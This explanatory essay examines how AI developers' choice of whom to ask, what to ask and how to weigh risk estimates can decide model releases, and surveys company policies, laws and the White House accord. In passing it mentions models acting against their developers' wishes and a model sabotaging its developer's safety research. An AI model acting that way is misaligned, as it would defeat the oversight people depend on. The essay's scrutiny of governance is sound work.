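# Conflicts of interest when AI developers choose the risk estimates behind release decisions

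## How the choice of estimates can decide whether a model is released

Many researchers, and some staff at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, think the AI models these companies train could contribute to a catastrophe. The usual examples are a terrorist who builds a biological weapon with a model's help, a cyberattack on essential services, and a system that acts outside human control. Before releasing a new model, its developer has to judge how great the danger is. The developer also usually decides whose estimate of the risk to use, and it makes money if that estimate is low enough to permit the release. Some people would leave that choice with the developer, some would add outside review, and some would give it to an independent body.

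A *release decision is* the decision to put a model into use, either publicly or only inside the company. A *risk limit* is the level of estimated risk above which the developer should not release a model. A *risk estimate* is any judgment of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe or how severe that catastrophe would be. It can be a probability, a verbal grade such as "very low", or a finding that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold.

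Older industries express both risk limits and risk estimates as numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

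AI developers mostly publish verbal grades and findings about whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of capability that triggers extra safeguards. They seldom publish probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a threshold is used as a proxy for risk but does not state how likely or severe the harm is. Two experts can therefore agree that a model falls short of the threshold and still disagree a hundredfold about the danger. Past accidents cannot settle the disagreement, because there are few or no past cases of rare and extreme events. Estimates therefore have to rely on people's judgment, and they depend on who is asked.

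### What a conflict of interest is

In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993), the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". In medicine, the primary interest might be a patient's welfare and the secondary interest a fee. In a release decision, the primary interest is public safety, and the secondary interests are whatever else the developer and its staff gain from the release.

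The definition describes circumstances, so the conflict exists whether or not it affects anyone's judgment. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, stresses that most secondary interests are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary one. He also explains why rules should address circumstances rather than motives. Establishing motives case by case would require intrusive investigation, outsiders could rarely be confident of the answer, and decision-makers do not always know their own motives.

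A conflict of interest differs from fraud, honest error and bias that occurs without a stake in the result. A developer that knew its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but reported that it could not, would be committing fraud. Thompson treats this as a different offence because the developer has already put the wrong interest first. An evaluator who misconfigures a test makes an honest error, which need not favour anyone. People also routinely give too narrow a range for an unknown quantity, even when they gain nothing by it. A stake in the result gives a reason to expect that the mistakes in many separate judgments will lean the same way.

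### How a stake bends an honest judgment

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, measured how far people's estimates lean toward their own side when they are rewarded for accuracy. They paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, with $100,000 in dispute. Both sides read the same 27 pages of background and testimony, and knew that the other side had read them too. Before bargaining, each student guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same papers, and earned money or marks for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. Among the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than defendants.

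An earlier experiment by the same three researchers with Colin Camerer, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), varied when people acquired a stake. As Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, some students learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and written down their guesses. Reviewing the series in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, meaning that readers who already have a side weigh the same facts differently. An AI company's staff are in the same position as the first group of students, because they know their side before the first test result comes in.

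Warning people about the bias did not help. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, people who heard about it expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune. Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case did help. Among the 23 pairs who did this, the gap fell to $4,676, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 96% settled out of court, compared with 65% of the other pairs. So good intentions give a developer little protection, though it may reduce the bias by making its staff argue against the release.

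The participants were students bargaining over an invented stake, though the researchers cite similar results for trial lawyers and for experienced negotiators of teachers' contracts. The gap also measures only how far apart the two sides were, and a developer's estimate has no opposing party's estimate to compare it with. Unlike a developer, the students had a judge's figure to aim at and a reward for hitting it. If a developer puts the yearly risk at 0.01% when it is really 1%, it will see nothing to correct that estimate in 99 years out of 100.

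### What a developer stands to gain and to lose

Anthropic's interests are the easiest to quantify because in November 2026 it became the first major AI lab to go public. Other developers have the same kinds of interests.

Holding back a strong model for half a year would put Anthropic's forecast revenue growth in doubt. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which credits Bloomberg for the total. Its stock market listing raised about $81 billion, and it ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Buyers were paying largely for future growth. Wang's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* compares the 2028 forecast with an annual pace of $47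 billion at the time.

Staff share in this directly. The company had about 5,300 employees in September, and employees' options and other equity were worth over $270 billion at the first day's closing price, as Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, calculated from the filings. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a lower total of $232 billion. Even that is more than $40 million per employee on average, in line with Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Because equity is so widely held, the people who test the models and write the risk assessments almost certainly own some. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal motive but not the company's.

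Developers also have an interest in staying ahead of their rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as claiming that the company will lose to its competitors unless it has AI do the work of improving AI. This interest is the hardest to guard against because it can look like a safety argument. Someone who believes their company is the most careful will conclude that a delay would give a less careful company the lead, and will then find reasons to think the current model is safe enough.

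A company also has financial reasons to be cautious, since it would lose customers and face lawsuits if its model caused a disaster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers it described to investors, and warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Liability is therefore a real deterrent, but only up to a point. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so once the damages exceed that amount, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra.

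Employees would also be among the victims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Fear for their own lives could offset the financial incentive, depending on how large the risk seems to them. Suppose a release would raise the value of an employee's $40 million stake by 1%, or $400,000, but carry a 0.1% chance of killing them. The employee would refuse on grounds of personal safety alone only if they valued their own life at more than $400 million. If the chance of death were 10%, that threshold would fall to $4 million. Self-preservation is therefore a strong deterrent only when the risk is large and employees perceive it as large. It has little effect at the small probabilities where most risk limits would sit, and none when employees have already persuaded themselves that the risk is small.

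Anthropic's corporate structure reflects this tension. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law under which Anthropic is incorporated requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members the company describes as "financially disinterested" elects a majority of the board, an arrangement that would have little point if money could not sway people with a financial stake.

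Thompson proposes judging the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely the secondary interest is to sway decisions and how much harm would follow. Influence is more likely when the gain is large relative to normal income, the tie is long and close, and the decision-maker has more discretion. The harm is greater when more is at stake and the consequences reach further, and smaller when independent reviewers can check the decision. A developer's release decision involves a severe conflict by nearly all of these measures. The gains are enormous, employees hold them for years, and risk estimation for AI has few settled methods to limit discretion. Independent review is the only one of these factors that a developer could change without giving up its business.

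### The five choices

A developer can influence an estimate without interfering with anyone's reasoning, through the *selection of estimates*. This consists of five choices: whom to ask, what to let them see, what to ask them, how much weight to give each answer, and what to publish.

The choice of experts matters because their views on AI risk are often public. From a few interviews or old posts, a developer can guess whether an expert's estimate will be high or low before seeing it.

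Even a sceptical expert can miss risks if their access to the model is limited. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that evaluators who can only put questions to a model and read its replies detect fewer risks than those with deeper access. An expert with limited access may therefore honestly report finding few risks, even if the model has more.

The wording of the question can change the estimate more than any disagreement among experts. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% concerns AI as a whole, so it is consistent with a "very low" grade for one model over one year. Many developers ask about *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each model adds only a little danger to the last one, every release passes, and the total danger climbs without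 showing up in any single assessment.

When risk estimates differ, a developer has to choose how to weigh them. It can average them, take the median, take the most worrying one, or read them all and then follow its own view.

What is published determines what everyone else learns. Ziosi and colleagues note that in many early audits that companies called external, the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto the release of bad results. A recent case was milder. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, and that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates.

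### Five estimates and one limit

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer's model passes if the estimated chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or below. Five experts give estimates of 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. The table shows the results of four rules for combining these estimates, first with all five and then with the highest ones left out. The geometric mean is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, where ten times higher and ten times lower are equal distances.

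| Estimates counted | Mean | Geometric mean | Highest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.73% (fail) | 0.14% (fail) | 3% (fail) | 0.1% (pass) |
| Without the 3% | 0.16% (fail) | 0.062% (pass) | 0.5% (fail) | 0.065% (pass) |
| Without the 3% and the 0.5% | 0.047% (pass) | 0.031% (pass) | 0.1% (pass) | 0.03% (pass) |

With the ordinary mean, the model's estimated risk is seven times the limit when all the experts are included, but well below it when the two with the highest estimates are left out. Leaving out the same two experts is also what it takes for the model to pass under a rule that uses the highest estimate, even though that rule seems the most cautious. With the geometric mean, the model passes after only one expert is left out.

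The median passes whether or not the worried experts are included, so omitting them gains the developer nothing. But this stability also means that the median would be the same if the two of the five experts who put the risk at five and thirty times the limit had both said 50%. Selection can still change the result, because omitting the *lowest* estimate raises the median to 0.3%, which fails. A developer that may choose its rule after seeing the answers can get a pass without omitting anyone, because the same five estimates fail on the mean but pass on the median.

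Leaving experts out is also far more effective than adding optimistic ones. To bring the mean under the limit while keeping all five experts, the developer would have to find 35 more who estimate the risk at 0.01%.

Real assessments seldom contain five precise probabilities. The choice of estimates can also decide a release when evaluators report only whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a developer consults five evaluators and two think the model has crossed it, the decision might depend on which evaluators the developer relies on. The effect of the choice is harder to notice with verbal grades, because "low" can cover both 0.03% and 0.5%.

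### Why honest estimators are not enough

Nobody in the example lied or shaded a number. Selection misleads even when every estimator is honest and, taken together, they are right.

Suppose that honest estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the correct value, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. About two thirds of them then fall between a tenth of the correct value and ten times that value. This is a wide spread, almost exactly that of the five invented estimates above. The lowest of three such estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the centre, so it is typically about a seventh of the correct value. The lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below, or about a fifteenth of the correct value.

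Now suppose the true risk is 0.5%, five times the limit. An honest expert picked at random has a 24% chance of giving an estimate that passes. If the developer asks three experts and uses the lowest estimate, the chance rises to 56%, and with five experts it rises to 75%. When bond sellers do this with credit ratings, it is called rating shopping. A developer can get the same effect without consulting several experts, by trying several test designs or definitions of the baseline and reporting the most favorable result.

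If readers know that a published figure is the lowest of five estimates, they can roughly correct for this by multiplying it by fifteen. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the developer asked five experts or only one. The correction is smaller when the experts share the same data and therefore the same mistakes, because their estimates differ less and the developer has less to choose from. But their agreement is then also weaker evidence that they are right.

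## Who decides now: company policies, laws and the White House accord

At the end of 2026, developers make nearly all of these choices themselves. Company policies, a few laws and an accord with the White House influence these choices mostly by specifying what a company must record and disclose. The company policies came first, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

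### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* that assesses the catastrophic risks of its models and explains its decisions about them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, sets out the procedure. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks some outsiders it trusts for comments.

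The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and how Anthropic will proceed with developing and releasing its models. They send the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, only after they have approved the report.

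At Anthropic, two people decide how much each estimate counts, and at least one of them, the chief executive, is a co-founder with a large stake in the company. They do not have to compare the estimates with a numerical risk limit. The company's report has to explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risks, so the same two people judge how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's earlier commitment was stricter. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

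The board and the Trust vote only when an argument about marginal risk, with other companies' models as the baseline, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. An extra check is sensible here because a company could use that argument to excuse almost any release. But Anthropic needs the argument only if it has concluded that the overall danger is high. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can therefore approve a release without those votes if they accept an estimate that the danger is low.

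The main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) about models acting against their developers' wishes are that the expected harm from known problems is "low" and that severe, pervasive, undetected problems are "very unlikely". The report also includes a review of this assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may well catch errors that the staff missed, but its review is not an outside opinion, since Anthropic trained Claude and sells it.

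### Review usually comes after release

Each Risk Report covers the models in public use on a set date, up to 30 days before publication, along with some that Anthropic uses only internally. The public models are therefore already released when outsiders first read the report. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate risk analysis. The policy's rules on external review apply to Risk Reports but not to these separate analyses, so Anthropic can fully comply with its policy and still make every release decision before an outside reviewer has commented.

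The August report described Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR published its review of one section on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. Anthropic dated the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, four days after the review. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran.) A late review cannot inform a decision the company has already made, though it can still embarrass the company or make it more careful next time.

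### When Anthropic has to call in a reviewer

An *external reviewer* is an organisation outside the developer that examines the developer's risk assessment and gives its own view. Anthropic must use at least one when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and development. The public version is significantly redacted if Anthropic has removed so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report's conclusions.

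That definition leaves out most of the dangers in the report. A model that could stand in for a world-leading specialist in designing biological weapons would cross another of Anthropic's thresholds, but external review of the risk estimate would still be optional. Anthropic singles out automated research because faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

The redaction test is the easier one for someone other than management to trigger, because the board or the Trust can find that a report meets it. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Before July, all staff with regular clearance received it. Employees who read the unredacted report can tell whether the company is hiding something important, but nearly all of them will own shares.

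It is harder to judge whether a model is highly capable, and that judgment is itself a risk estimate. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also does so if it sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

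To cross the threshold, the pace of progress must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. The second condition matters if progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain. But the company is moving no faster than it did in its best years without much AI help, so it has not crossed the threshold.

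Anthropic settled that point in July 2026, when it revised the threshold for the second time since February. It explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect one. The published explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic was deciding what would count as crossing the threshold when it already found it hard to judge which side its models were on. In February, Anthropic (2026) had written that ruling out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold, for automated research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

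In August, Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold, but METR thought it plausible that the company had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold. In a system card the day before, the company had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. According to Zinner, the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

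This leaves a gap in the review rule, which applies to reports that cover a highly capable *model*. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by about February 2027. If the company decides that no single model in it has crossed the threshold, it could argue that review is not compulsory, even though it has told investors that it has met the threshold. Elsewhere, the policy lists external review among the company's plans for when it reaches this point, but a footnote describes those plans as a summary of commitments made in other sections, so they may not add a separate duty.

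Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, whatever the estimates are. This is the strongest check in the policy because a low estimate cannot prevent the review. However, the review may be private, and it happens only if the Trust requests it. The founders and employees can also together overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's stock market filing.

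### Who can be a reviewer, and what a reviewer can do

Anthropic picks the external reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. They need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also must not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic.

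These rules deal with direct financial ties better than with dependence. Even a reviewer who owns no shares has a reason to be lenient if they want to be invited back. Anthropic recognises the problem and says it should not use teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. Read literally, that would allow a team that gets nine tenths of its income from them. METR is less dependent because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work. But Chan and Huamani report that AI companies give it access to models and free usage, which it also needs for its own research. The rules do not mention donors, who might own Anthropic shares, or interests in rival companies, which could make a reviewer too harsh.

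Within a week of giving the report to the board and the Trust, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. Thirty days is also short for a thorough investigation. For one of its two reports that autumn, METR studied internal data that Anthropic had provided over about 11 weeks.

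Reviewers in this process see much more than the public does. Anthropic may withhold material from them only where the law forbids sharing it or where sharing it would endanger the company's legal rights. It can, however, give different sections to different reviewers, so it need not show any one outsider the whole argument. This makes sense if one group knows about biology and another about computer security, but a reviewer who sees only one section may miss an assumption in another section that the first depends on.

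Anthropic also sets the questions for reviewers. They comment on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. They also judge the redactions, including whether the missing material matters to any disagreement. These questions are broad enough for a reviewer to challenge the central estimate, but a reviewer cannot change it or stop a release.

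Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. METR's terms sound broader. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had a *redaction right*, a contractual right to remove non-public information from what the reviewer publishes. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any findings depended heavily on the removed material. Readers can then tell that evidence is missing, although they cannot judge it themselves.

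About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That check could show that the right people approved a report on time, but it does not cover whether they judged the risk correctly.

Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement in the long run would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. It describes its own external reviews as an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures exist for them.

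### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reads the test results, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's safety committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

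OpenAI decides when to involve outside experts and chooses who they are. If it thinks a release calls for deeper testing, it will work with third-party evaluators where they are available and the work is feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence. Anthropic's rules are more specific about who may serve as a reviewer, while OpenAI's are clearer about the board's power to overturn a decision. At both companies, the developer's own people decide how much an outside opinion counts.

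OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must disclose the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This resembles Anthropic's argument about marginal risk, but it does not automatically trigger a vote by a body like the Trust.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is similar. Under the February 2025 version, the company tests its models for signs that they are approaching a "critical capability level", at which they could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model shows these signs, staff prepare a response plan, which internal councils at Google DeepMind or its parent company review and approve. Google employees handle each stage, so the company does not need an outside estimate to complete the process.

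### What the law requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the strictest rule on outside assessors. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must test their most powerful models and also appoint qualified independent evaluators to test them.

The Code exempts a developer from bringing in outsiders in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as another model that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

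The exemption for failed searches is hard to abuse without leaving evidence, because the call is public. The one for similar models depends more on the developer's own judgment, since the developer first makes the case that its new model is no more dangerous than the old one. As with Anthropic's threshold, a reassuring internal estimate can remove the need for an outside one, but here a regulator can object. Developers send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission does not have to approve each release, but the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts when the developer's information is not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. Of the arrangements described here that are now in force, only this one lets someone other than the developer choose the assessor.

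California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by reporting that. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This constrains fraud but does little about selection, because a company that reports only the most reassuring of several honest opinions may not have said anything false.

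New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither state chooses the assessors or makes developers hire them. A federal executive order of June 2026 covers testing before release but leaves it voluntary, so a developer that expects an unwelcome result can decline.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed a safety accord at the White House. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The signatories called it "morally binding", but its standards are voluntary, as CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary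 controls* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility of federal legislation.

Of the four layers, only the audits require anyone from outside the company, so the meaning of "independent" matters a great deal. In ordinary financial auditing, auditors are called independent even though the company being audited selects and pays them. By that standard, a developer could choose a firm that hopes for more of its business. A stricter standard would rule out any firm the developer had chosen. Because the accord is voluntary, each signatory can in practice use the standard it prefers, since nobody can penalise it for choosing the looser one. An audit can also check only whether a company followed its own procedures, as Anthropic's yearly check does, without assessing the risk estimate.

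Board oversight does not remove the conflict of interest, because directors, though more detached than the team that built the model, are responsible for the company's commercial success, and many own its stock. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord may do more than that for a company that had no outside audits before. For a developer like Anthropic, which already had a written review process, it need not change who chooses the risk estimates.

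The table shows who makes each of the five choices under each arrangement. "Developer" means the company decides, even where it must disclose what it did.

| Arrangement | Whom to ask | What they may see | What to ask them | How much weight to give the answers | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Developer, with the Trust's approval | Developer, but in a full review every section goes to at least one reviewer | Developer, through a fixed list of topics | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Developer redacts its report; reviewers publish their own comments without confidential information |
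| OpenAI's framework | Developer | Developer | Developer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Developer |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Developer | Developer | Developer | Internal councils | Developer |
| EU Code and AI Act | Developer; the Commission can appoint its own experts | Developer, which must give adequate access; the Commission can demand access for its own evaluation | Developer; the Commission in its own evaluation | Developer, subject to enforcement by the Commission | Developer, which sends the full report to the AI Office |
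| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must summarise its assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| White House accord | Developer in practice | Developer in practice | Developer in practice | Developer, with oversight by its board | Developer in practice |

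## The case for leaving the choice with developers

Most supporters of developer choice argue that the current alternatives would be worse, and few defend it as a permanent arrangement. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That May, a senator asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how much a European-style system of government approval before release would hurt America in its race with China, and Altman said it would be disastrous. Anthropic's support is more conditional. One goal in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for developers everywhere to follow safe practices enforced by regulation, but the company will not bind itself to the strictest standards while its rivals remain free to ignore them.

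Vance and Altman objected to government control over releases. Someone could agree with them and still want outsiders to choose the risk estimates, so each argument below has to justify developers' control of both the estimates and the release.

### Developers see more of the evidence

A developer knows what it trained a model on, can run the model without safeguards and watches its own staff use it every day, while outsiders see what the company shows them. The right tests also change quickly. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's most accurate tests changed too often for even its own board to approve them beforehand. An outside body would find it harder to keep up with these changes.

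But a developer can know its model well and still test it poorly. Looking back on its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions make a model look less capable than it is and so lower the risk estimate, though Anthropic thought the effect was probably small.

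A defender can reply that the company found and published the fault itself, and that outsiders with less access might have missed it. That is a good reason for developers to run many of the tests, but a weaker one for letting them choose who else interprets the results, because they could give the same results to experts someone else chose.

### Whoever answers for the outcome should weigh the advice

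Experts will disagree, and someone has to decide what to do. If a release goes badly, the executives who approved it may lose their jobs and their company may face lawsuits. An outside reviewer risks much less. People would blame a reviewer who cleared a dangerous model, but hardly anyone would notice the medical advances lost if a reviewer blocked a safe one. Outside reviewers might therefore overestimate the risk.

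Developers do not answer for the whole outcome either. Most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the company, and its liability is limited to what it owns. It can also be hard to tell who is accountable. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier says he has seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic's policy does name the two executives who decide, but the company can revise that policy.

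Defenders also worry about who would decide instead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for judging the strength of its own safety arguments, but he grants that it is fair to ask critics whether they want the government to have an arbitrary veto that it could use as "limitless leverage". An official who can hold up a release can demand favours unrelated to safety.

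This is a serious objection to a government veto, but whoever makes the decision need not also choose the estimates. British chancellors decide the budget, but since 2010 an independent office has produced the official economic forecasts they use. A chief executive could likewise keep the final decision while someone else chose the experts and published their answers.

### Sharing the evidence could leak it

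Some of the best evidence about risk is also the information rivals would most like to have. To show how much AI has sped up its research, a company has to reveal how fast it is progressing and why. Details of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. Anthropic's policy therefore allows redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, and to comply with the law. In July 2026, the company also restricted its own staff's access to the full Risk Report because some of the material was too sensitive to circulate widely.

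Still, at least 200 employees can already read that report, so ten outsiders who had promised to keep it secret would increase the number of readers by at most 5%. The outsiders' computers might be easier to hack, especially if they held secrets from several companies, and nobody can undo a leak. Those risks justify admitting few reviewers and having them work on the developer's premises, but they don't justify letting the developer choose the reviewers, since someone appointed by a regulator could work under the same restrictions. The public also cannot tell whether a developer redacted something to protect a trade secret or to hide bad news.

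### Outside bodies are new and slow

External review of AI risk is still an experiment, even for Anthropic. An inexperienced reviewer could miss a danger and give false comfort, or hold up a safe model over a misunderstanding. Reviewers also have little time. Mowshowitz put the gap between new models at about two months, so a three-month review would often end after the next model was out.

He made that point about Anthropic's own Risk Reports, which come out less often than its models. Developers are also struggling to keep up with their own releases, but unlike reviewers, they can slow those releases down. Outside bodies lack experience partly because developers have rarely given them access. Defenders can fairly answer that expertise takes years to build and release decisions are happening now. This supports a transition period, but the argument should weaken as outside bodies complete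 more reviews.

### One careful company among less careful rivals

Anthropic's most developed argument is that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. The least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument led the company to drop its earlier promise, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), to keep risks "below acceptable levels" whatever its rivals did.

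A company that accepts this reasoning can judge its model by its marginal risk, with rivals' models as the baseline. Suppose it puts the yearly chance that someone uses its model to cause a catastrophe at 0.5%, five times an invented limit of 0.1%. Some of those people would have succeeded with a rival's model anyway. If *s* is the share of the danger that would exist anyway, then:

marginal risk = 0.5% × (1 − *s*)

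If *s* is 50%, the marginal risk is 0.25% and the model fails. If *s* is 90%, the marginal risk is 0.05% and the model passes, with the result changing at 80%. The company can therefore choose a higher estimate of its rivals' danger to make its model pass, without changing the estimate for the model itself.

To estimate *s*, the company has to judge how capable its rivals' models are, how well their safeguards work and what is coming next. It has to do this mostly from the outside, knowing much less about those models than about its own. If outsiders see too little to judge a developer's model, the same objection applies to the developer's judgment of its competitors.

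The same problem affects Anthropic's remaining promises to delay. The company says it will delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads the field and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay if all its rivals at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies. Mowshowitz points out that neither promise covers the most likely case, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards.

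The subtraction also works better for some risks than others. A terrorist who cannot use one model may turn to another, so the two models' risks overlap. But if Anthropic's model sabotaged Anthropic's safety research, an equally untrustworthy model at OpenAI would not reduce the harm, so those risks add together.

The danger from rivals' models also isn't fixed. Anthropic's definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a strong release can push competitors to hurry out their own. Those competitors can also make the same argument about their models. If three companies had interchangeable models, any of which would give a terrorist the same help, withdrawing one would change nothing. Each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero while the public still faced a 0.5% chance of catastrophe every year.

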